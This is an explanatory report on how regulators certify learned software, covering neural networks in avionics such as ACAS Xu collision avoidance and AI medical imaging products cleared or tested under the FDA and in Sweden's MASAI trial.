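Aircraft manufacturers classify each function by the worst effect its failure could have, and the class determines how strictly they must develop the flight software. The usual standard is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. Regulators do not ask manufacturers to measure the software's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the numerical target formally excludes software faults.

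| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the system, per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Under 1 in 1 billion | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | Under 1 in 10 million | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Under 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Under 1 in 1,000, as a guide | No structural requirement |

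At level A, engineers break the system's requirements down into detailed software requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it. They also trace every line of code back to a requirement, so that the program contains only what the requirements call for. Reviewers check each stage. The engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

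The rule in TCAS II shows how the strictest structural test works. The alarm sounds only if the time to closest approach is short enough *and* the aircraft are converging in height. Testers need one case in which both conditions hold, where the alarm must sound, and two in which only one holds, a different one each time, where it must not. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the alarm would sound in all three cases and expose the mistake.

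### Why a trained network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they explain that an engineer can write the requirement "find the runway in the camera image" but can't break it down into rules about individual pixels. The training examples replace the detailed requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in the network implements.

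Structural testing also loses its value. The code that runs a typical network is a short loop of multiplications and additions that processes every image in the same way. A single test can therefore exercise all of the code, whether or not the network has learned to find runways.

Engineers can review and test the loop itself with ordinary methods, like any other code. They need a separate argument that the weights are good. They also have to show that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft's smaller computer as on the powerful computers used for training.

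### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this separate argument *learning assurance*, meaning evidence that a learned component's data, training and testing justify trust in it. EASA developed the idea in two projects with the company Daedalean. Most of the detail is in EASA's concept papers, which describe, ahead of formal rules, the evidence manufacturers should expect to provide. A camera system that finds runways can serve as an example.

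The manufacturer first declares the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the component should work. For the camera, these might include distance, approach angle, visibility, time of day, runway surface and snow cover. The declaration also defines when the rest of the aircraft should ignore the component.

Next, the manufacturer has to show that the data are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning common and rare conditions appear in suitable proportions. The amount of data needed for completeness grows quickly with the number of conditions. If each of the six conditions has five ranges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A set of 100,000 images would contain about six for each combination if they were spread evenly, but real images never are, so some combinations would have fewer. The team must also check the labels and keep the training,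 validation and test images apart.

The training records should let an auditor trace the finished network back through every training run and preparation step to the raw data. If the network later misses a snow-covered runway in a camera image, investigators can check whether the training set contained images of snow-covered runways.

The manufacturer must then show that the network *generalises*, meaning that it performs well on cases it has not seen. EASA's concept paper asks for a numerical bound on the difference between performance on the available data and performance in the whole domain. Statistical learning theory supplies such bounds. In a simple version, with *N* possible networks, *n* independent training examples and 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the error rate in training by at most:

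√((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

A network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each is tiny by modern standards, but it has 2 to the power 425,760 possible settings. With a million training examples, the bound is 38 percentage points. Lowering it to one point would take about 1.5 billion examples. Testing the finished network on fresh data gives a tighter bound, because the number of possible settings no longer matters. Ten thousand independent test images give a bound of 1.2 points, which is useful but far from the targets for levels A and B.

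*Robustness* means that small disturbances, such as camera noise or a reading slightly outside the usual range, do not change the system's answer. Testers can add disturbances and check whether the answer changes. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that no disturbance below a given size will change it. EASA (2024) announced the results of a two-year study of methods for data representativeness, generalisation and robustness, the three areas where manufacturers most needed practical techniques.

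Finally, the operator monitors the component in service. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists what authorities should ask about, including falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The aircraft also has to record enough data for accident investigators to reconstruct what the component did.

### Where the rules stand

None of this is settled law yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Europe as starting with general standards and working towards applications, while the United States is doing the reverse.

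On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA did not mention one in its September summary of its work. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, hand-written symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present, according to EASA (2026).

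The industry standard is behind schedule. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has worked since 2019 on the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The publication target has moved from the end of 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with supporting information and worked examples due in June 2027.

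The first edition will cover only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze. It will also go no higher than level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has set the same limit for its first approvals. Manufacturers therefore have no agreed way to certify a neural network for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

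The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles new questions case by case. In its best-documented case, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes to pilots with a small neural network. The company chose a level D function so that a bad recommendation would do little harm. It described the network's operating domain, data, training and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. The network got no concessions for being only one part of a larger system.

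The FAA's research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) appeared in June but covers work that ended in September 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and examines *run-time assurance*, in which another system monitors the learned component during flight and can take over. In theory, this could solve the problem of the billion-hour target. If the network fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup misses one in 100,000 of those failures, the pair fails once in a billion hours.

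That calculation assumes that the network and the backup fail independently. Butler and Finelli found no way to justify such an assumption at these low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini explain why it is often wrong. A situation that causes one system to fail is likely to be difficult for the other too. If the backup fails in one in 100 of the cases where the network fails, the pair fails once in a million hours.

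### Collision avoidance, from rules to tables

Researchers have worked through these problems most fully for collision avoidance. TCAS II follows hand-written rules and often raises unnecessary alarms. Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces those rules with tables that a computer calculates from a probabilistic model. Engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move after each instruction, and how bad a collision or an unnecessary alarm would be. The computer then finds the best instruction for every situation.

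Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and an alarm costs 5. If the risk of collision is one in 1,000 without an alarm and one in 10,000 with it, staying silent has an expected cost of 10 and sounding the alarm a cost of 6, so the system should sound it. Real encounters last many seconds, and each instruction affects the next choice. The computer therefore works backwards from the moment of closest approach, using:

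Q(s, a) = −cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is an instruction and *s′* is a situation that might follow. *Q* is the score for giving instruction *a* now and the best instructions afterwards. This method, called *dynamic programming*, optimises the table without learning it from examples. ACAS X is therefore still a mechanistic system, although nobody wrote its individual decisions by hand.

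The tables are very large. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turns has seven inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and five possible outputs: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores change smoothly reduced it to just over 2 GB, but they estimated that older certified computers would need a table under 120 MB. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they looked for a smaller form of the table.

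### From tables to networks

Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. Minimising ordinary squared error did not work well, because the best and second-best instructions often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. In one test, a network trained this way matched only 72–74% of the table's turn instructions. That rose to 90–94% when the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the best instruction.

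In simulations of millions of encounters, the finished networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The researchers attribute this to the networks' smooth output, which removes the jumps between neighbouring points in the table. This complicates certification because, if the table is the specification, every difference from it is an error, even one that makes flying safer.

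*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) measured those differences in five of the 45 networks that researchers commonly use. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of situations where it gave no alert, but in only 57–70% of those where it gave a turn advisory. An overall average would have hidden this gap, because most situations need no alert. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one, and the networks may have learned from an earlier version of the tables, but the result still rules out using these networks as exact substitutes.

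### What formal verification proved

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those no tester would think to try. The collision-avoidance networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. A unit is on in the first case and off in the second, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula. A solver called Reluplex searches these patterns and either finds an input that breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists.

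Each network has 300 such units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex rules out most of them without examining them one by one, but its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Each property covers only a limited type of encounter, so these proofs do not establish that a network gives the right instruction everywhere. The developers also checked some properties on only a few of the 45 networks.

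Boniol and colleagues then checked the same ten properties on the tables. Four of them, including some that researchers had previously proved for networks, failed on at least one of the five tables. A network that satisfies a property the table violates must differ from the table somewhere. A solver can't determine whether the table is flawed or the property is too strict, so an engineer has to decide what the system should do.

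### Falling back on the table

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the network but using the original table wherever the network might be wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how the design works:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small boxes.
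2. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network's instructions agree with the table throughout the box.
3. If the proof fails, the engineers store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
4. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if the encounter is not there.

The fallback therefore covers boxes where the network is right but the tool could not prove it. The 2021 test covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before they reached the same height. The networks agreed with the table in about 95–96% of cases.

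Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored each wrong answer as an exception. With its exceptions, the system matches the table at all grid points, though a worse network needs a longer list of them.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
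| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of instructions, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report large savings when they compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs. But the full table covers many more situations and stores a score for every instruction, while their systems store only the best one. In the fairer comparison in the last row, which is calculated from the number of grid points, both hybrids are larger than the list they replace. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and they present their work as a demonstration of the method, not a guide to the size of a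 real product.

The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, so the two may give different instructions between grid points. The 2021 design avoids this problem because its proofs cover whole boxes.

For certification, the design replaces a statistical estimate with a check of every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that the design satisfies EASA's demand for a generalisation bound because the bound is zero on the grid. The check is possible only because the table already contains the right answer for every point, and no such table exists for recognising runways. The design also keeps the old system in use, since engineers need the full table to check every new network and the aircraft carries part of it.

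Boniol and colleagues question whether collision avoidance needs a neural network. They converted each table into a *binary decision diagram*, a series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. This reduced each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and preserved every instruction exactly. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were also faster on average than both the tables and the networks.

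Part of that saving comes from discarding the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. Christensen and colleagues' hybrids also discard the scores. The networks from Julian and colleagues keep them, which remains one advantage of that approach. For encounters with a single aircraft, an exact method with no learning gives a small, fast system that is much easier to certify.

### Whether good process is enough

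Critics object that following a careful process does not measure how often the product fails. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review written 20 years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more reliable. They also reported that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They had earlier summed up the regulators' position as demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting an "insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that the rate had been achieved.

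Defenders of the avionics standard reply that certification should rest on process because such low rates cannot be measured. The standard reflects the same view. In a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it offers no guidance on predicting reliability because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Certifiers can also point to the long service record of software developed this way. That record is encouraging, but it comes from conventional software and provides little evidence about neural networks.

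Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better account of what process evidence can do. Careful development raises the chance that a program has no faults at all, and a program without faults never fails. The expected failure rate is then:

expected rate = P(the program has a fault) × failure rate if it has one

If engineers have good grounds to be 99.9% sure that a program is free of faults, and tests show that even a faulty version would fail less than once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is below one in a billion hours. This argument may work for a short, well-specified program, but not for a neural network that detects runways in camera images and is known to miss some, because the probability of a fault is then 1 and the expected failure rate is simply the measured one. Evidence about the development process alone is therefore weaker support for a learned system than for a conventional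 one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern at the FAA, which thinks the draft of ED-324 concentrates too much on development and too little on the finished network. The agency wants manufacturers to set requirements for the deployed system's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and its behaviour outside the operating domain, and then show that the system meets them. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who can measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

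It is practical to measure failure rates at the levels where regulators are preparing to accept learned components. Showing that a component meets a level C target of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each could collect those hours in one year, with the new component running in the background while the crew relies on the old one.

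## Clearing learned medical imaging software and its later changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted far more learned systems than aviation regulators have, partly because it rarely asks for a measured failure rate. For most imaging software, a company only has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

Hospitals and screening programmes decide whether to retire the older product; the FDA does not order them to. Many keep both products, and the older one often stays in use until its maker stops supporting it or the hospital buys a new scanner.

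### What a 510(k) application has to show

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging devices fall into the middle one. Before selling such a device, a company usually has to send the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The company must then wait until the agency finds the device "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains. The older device is called the *predicate*. For imaging software, the process usually runs like this:

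1. The company chooses a predicate and writes the *indications for use*, which state what the device is for and which patients it suits.
2. It compares the two devices. They must have the same intended use. The technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective.
3. It runs *stand-alone tests*, in which the software works without a doctor on images whose correct answers are known. For detection software, these tests count the lesions found and the false marks.
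4. If the software is meant to help a doctor find or diagnose disease, the company may also need a *reader study*, in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without it.
5. FDA reviewers examine the evidence, often put the application on hold while they ask for more, and then decide.

Reader studies often report the area under the curve (AUC). If *S* is the suspicion score a radiologist gives a scan, then:

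AUC = P(S_diseased > S_healthy) + ½ P(S_diseased = S_healthy)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every scan with disease above every healthy one gives 1.

A reader study is an imperfect guide to clinical practice. In breast screening, about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, so a study would need about 20,000 unselected mammograms to include 100 cancers. Companies usually add cancer cases instead, but radiologists who know that many of the scans show cancer may read them differently than they would in routine screening.

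Comparing each new device with a predicate can also let small losses in performance add up over several generations, because a cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. The same could happen with successive versions of a bank's fraud model.

### From formulas to networks in CT images

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles. For each ray, it compares the intensity *I₀* that went in with the intensity *I* that came out. The value *p* = ln(*I₀*/*I*) is the total absorption along that ray's path. *Reconstruction* turns millions of these totals into a picture of how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays.

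The classic method, filtered back projection, is a formula. The computer sharpens the view from each angle *θ* with a fixed filter, giving *q_θ*, then spreads each view back across the picture and adds them all up:

f(x, y) = ∫₀^π q_θ(x cos θ + y sin θ) dθ

The formula is fast, but it turns random variation in the measurements into visible grain. That variation grows as the radiation dose falls, and halving the dose increases it by about 41%.

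*Iterative reconstruction* reduces the grain by using a model of the scanner. The computer starts with a trial image *x*, calculates the measurements that image would have produced, and adjusts it to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − [Ax]ᵢ)² + β R(x)

Here *A* describes the path of the rays, the weights *wᵢ* give noisy measurements less influence, and *R* penalises grainy images. The engineer chooses *β*, which sets the amount of smoothing. Radiologists have complained that the resulting images can look "blotchy" or "plastic", according to *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025).

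In learned reconstruction, developers train a neural network on high-dose and low-dose scans so that it learns what a clean image should look like. Some products keep part of the older method. GE's uses the same model of measurement noise as its predecessor, ASiR-V, but replaces the hand-built description of the scanned object with a network.

### What equivalence means for an image

GE's November 2018 application to sell this product shows how the FDA judges such a change. Its public summary appears in Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*. GE named ASiR-V as the main predicate. It designed the network's images to have the grain of filtered back projection and to match ASiR-V on noise, sharpness and the visibility of faint objects.

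GE's engineers reconstructed the same raw scans with both methods, so the dose was identical. They scanned *phantoms*, objects with known contents that stand in for patients, and measured noise, resolution, streaks and the visibility of faint targets. They also reconstructed 60 past patient scans both ways. Nine radiologists, three for each region of the body, rated the images for diagnostic use on a five-point scale. One radiologist then checked small and faint lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and confirmed that the images had diagnostic quality.

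The FDA cleared the product on 12 April 2019 for imaging the head, body, heart and blood vessels of patients of all ages. Equivalence here meant that the images served the same purpose, performed as well on phantoms and looked good enough to radiologists. The summary does not report how many lesions radiologists found or missed with each method.

FDA staff defend this approach and explain its limits in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026). They note that doctors use a general-purpose scanner for so many tasks that a clinical study of each would be impractical. A company that wants to claim better detection of a particular disease must supply evidence for that claim. Users should therefore not assume that a device cleared for general use has been tested for every task.

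Hospitals can do some of that testing themselves. If a hospital keeps the raw data from a scan, it can reconstruct the scan with both methods and compare the images without giving the patient any more radiation.

### Lost and invented detail

Delfino and colleagues show that an image reconstructed with machine learning can look good even when a lesion is missing from it. They added an artificial lesion to a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scan, then used a conventional method and a learned one to reconstruct the scan from a quarter and from an eighth of the usual data. The lesion was visible in both methods' images with a quarter of the data, but in neither with an eighth. The conventional image made from an eighth of the data was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, but the learned one still looked fit for diagnosis. The learned image even had a smaller average pixel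 error than the conventional image made from a quarter of the data, in which the lesion was visible.

A general result from information theory explains why the network could not bring the lesion back. If *X* is the patient's anatomy, *Y* the measurements and *G(Y)* the reconstructed image, then:

information about X in G(Y) ≤ information about X in Y

A network can make the measured information easier to see. It can also fill gaps with what is typical of its training images, and so could leave out a small tumour, which is not typical. Sometimes it adds false details. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose MRI images, produced with a network, showed cartilage damage in his hip that was not there. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

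Delfino and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jensen and colleagues, in which three radiologists looked for 161 liver tumours in CT images. The radiologists rated low-dose images reconstructed with machine learning slightly higher than standard-dose images reconstructed with filtered back projection, at 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But they found only 136 tumours in the machine learning images, compared with 159 in the conventional ones. The study changed both the dose and the algorithm, so it could not show which had caused the loss.

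To separate the effects of dose and reconstruction method, Njølstad and colleagues scanned 44 patients with known liver tumours three times in quick succession, at full dose and at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed every scan with both ASiR-V and GE's network. Two radiologists searched the images without knowing the dose or the method. The table covers the 233 lesions no larger than 10 mm, with some counts calculated from the published totals. A lesion counts as found if either radiologist reported it.

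| Dose | Noise, ASiR-V | Noise, network | Small lesions found, ASiR-V | Small lesions found, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.2 | 7.0 | 185 | 184 |
| 54% | 13.5 | 8.1 | 130 | 128 |
| 36% | 15.4 | 8.8 | 102 | 105 |

The choice of algorithm hardly affected detection at a given dose, but lowering the dose made detection much worse. The network's smooth images made this loss hard to notice. At 36% of the dose, they had less noise than ASiR-V's at full dose, but the radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions in them. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, which compared the same two methods, was more favourable to the network, with one of the two readers finding significantly more tumours when using it. Neither study suggests that the network itself hides lesions, but a hospital that sees its clean images may wrongly conclude that it can safely use less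 radiation.

Clearance evidence can encourage that conclusion. For another learned CT product, Innolitics lists a study that compared 20 low-dose images reconstructed by the product with 20 standard-dose images reconstructed by filtered back projection. Readers rated the low-dose images as equivalent or better on a five-point scale. In Jensen's study, this kind of rating did not reveal the missing tumours.

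FDA scientists reported preliminary evidence from simulated phantoms that learned noise reduction performs differently on children than on adults.

The phantom tests are in dispute. The FDA offers companies a free tool that uses a mathematical "observer" to detect faint targets in phantom images. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the locations of the targets are known in advance, whereas a radiologist must search for a tumour that may not exist. Xin He, an FDA scientist, and the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) asked the agency in August 2025 to withdraw the tool. PEER argues that it exaggerates how far hospitals can safely cut the dose.

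The FDA (2026) refused in May, replying that the tool is optional, that its results alone cannot support claims about patients or diseases, and that researchers have used such mathematical observers for over two decades. These points fairly defend the tool as one test among several. The liver study, however, supports the complaint about dose. In earlier phantom studies, GE's network made faint targets easier to detect, but that advantage did not appear when radiologists searched for lesions in patients.

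### Mammography software that did not help

*Computer-aided detection* software marks suspicious places on an image for a radiologist to examine. For older mammogram versions, designers wrote filters to find tiny bright specks and dense lumps. They chose which features to measure, such as size, contrast and how spiky an edge looked, and used a fixed statistical rule to select the spots to mark. They often fitted that rule to examples, so these systems were only partly mechanistic. In newer versions, a deep neural network learns the features from mammograms labelled with the eventual diagnosis.

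The FDA approved the first of the older mammography systems in 1998, under a stricter procedure than the 510(k). The software had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began paying extra for its use, and most US screening centres adopted it. Large studies of its effect in ordinary practice came later.

*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven centres began using computer-aided detection software then, so the researchers could compare those centres' results before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms taken at 66 centres from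 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of them with the software and 129,807 without it. In both studies, the researchers checked which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of the mammogram.

| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
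| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Fenton's study found a fall in specificity that chance could not explain and a rise in sensitivity that could easily have been chance. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Taken at face value, the figures mean one more cancer found and about 600 more false alarms for every 20,000 mammograms.

Only seven centres in the earlier study had adopted the software, and their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. Lehman's study covered later years, digital images and far more use of the software, and still found no benefit on any measure. Neither study randomly assigned women, so centres with the software may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. These radiologists' odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower when they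 used the software.

False marks are a plausible explanation. If the software puts two false marks on each woman's mammogram and 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist has to dismiss about 400 false marks for every cancer. The radiologist may learn to ignore the marks and so gain nothing from them, or may trust them and perhaps look less carefully at the unmarked areas.

Deep learning software makes fewer false marks than the older software, so it may well do better. But the older software's record shows that a good stand-alone score does not guarantee that users will make better decisions. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) makes the same point in arguing for stricter evidence requirements before and after sale.

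### How Sweden tested a change to breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial measured patient outcomes before the screening programme changed its routine. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a commercial AI system.

In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software therefore replaced many second readings by people, and no mechanistic system was involved.

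The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last appointment. These include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI group's rate could be at most a fifth higher than the other group's.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading work fell by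 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial does not establish the 12% cut in interval cancers that some news reports attributed to AI, because the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not enrolled enough women to show superiority.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers than standard reading but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many belong in each group.

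MASAI is still far stronger evidence than either a reader study or a clearance. It tested the whole procedure on ordinary patients and counted the cancers that the procedure missed. But the trial took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the final results, and developers may have changed the software several times in that time. The result does not transfer directly to the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

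### The dispute over review before sale

Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to relax the 510(k) requirement for software that detects or diagnoses disease and software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance for one such product could have sold others without a new application. A clearance for detection software would also have counted for diagnosis software, and vice versa. In return, companies would have had to monitor their products after sale, disclose more about them and train their users.

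The law lets the FDA exempt a type of device from review if review is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. One consideration is whether users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone. By law, the petition also counts as granted if the agency does not answer within 180 days, a period that would have ended around 20 April 2026.

Harrison.ai argues that the present rules deprive American patients of useful tools. Its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* contrasts software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings with the company's nine US clearances, which cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. It estimates that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. These figures come from a company that would gain from changing the rules, but the harm it describes is real, because a missed collapsed lung hurts a patient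 even when the cause is a lack of software rather than a bad product.

The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it gave these reasons:

- A clearance shows that one product met the standard. It does not show that the company can develop a different product well, or even that it developed the first one itself.
- Detecting a suspicious area and judging whether it is cancer are different tasks that need different tests.
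- Radiologists cannot reliably spot the software's errors by looking at the image. In breast screening, it often takes a biopsy to learn whether an alarm was false.
- The petition gave the FDA no way to assess each company's monitoring plan.

Over several years, according to the letter, the FDA put on hold every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software. The reasons always included problems with performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai takes this as a sign that the FDA should rethink its requirements. Holds on every application could mean that the requirements are unclear or excessive, but they also undermine the petition's main premise that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product properly. It would help to know how often the extra review led a company to change or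 withdraw its software rather than supply more paperwork.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, including one from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA (2026) warned that AI failures can go unnoticed because a missed finding looks the same as a healthy scan. It also argued that software that works on mammograms may do badly on lung scans, and that monitoring after sale is too weak to replace review before sale. It wants both companies and radiologists to report falling performance to the FDA.

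The American College of Radiology (2026) set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, rather than opposing it outright. These included public summaries of each product's performance and compulsory participation in an independent national registry. Its members worried that hospitals would have to take over the FDA's checks without payment. Large hospitals might manage this, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. Some members also worried about the effects on liability.

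The College and Harrison.ai both suggest that stand-alone tests could replace some reader studies when qualified radiologists use the software. The mammography studies are evidence against this, since qualified radiologists did no better with the older software than without it. Reader studies in artificial conditions may also miss such a failure, which is a good reason to measure results in practice, whichever test is done before the software is sold.

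### Approving later changes in advance

A learned system may need retraining after it goes on sale, for example because hospitals buy new scanners. If every significant change needed a new 510(k), companies might leave outdated software in use. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

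A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their possible benefits and risks. For example, the plan for software that flags collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays might allow the company to retrain the network twice a year on X-rays from more hospitals. The company would test each new version on 2,000 X-rays that the developers have never used. It would have to show that the new version's detection rate for collapsed lungs is no more than two percentage points below that of the originally cleared version, and that the new version raises no more false alarms. The company would also check the results for each brand of scanner and tell hospitals what had changed.

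If a retrained version passes the test and produces a fifth fewer false alarms, the company can release it without a new application, because the plan covers both the change and the test. If the company also trains the network to flag possible lung cancer, it needs a new application, however accurate the result, because the software now has a different medical purpose. It would also need one if a version failed the test and the company then wanted to release it under a new margin of three points.

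The law behind these plans guards against gradual decline by requiring another company that uses the software as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with one changed under the plan.

When the FDA refused the petition, it suggested that companies use these plans to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted. Harrison.ai replied, correctly, that the plans do not solve its main problem. A plan makes it easier to improve a cleared product, but a company that wants to add dozens of new findings still has to produce evidence for each. RSNA wants the plans to become compulsory and wants radiologists to have a formal way to request changes to them.

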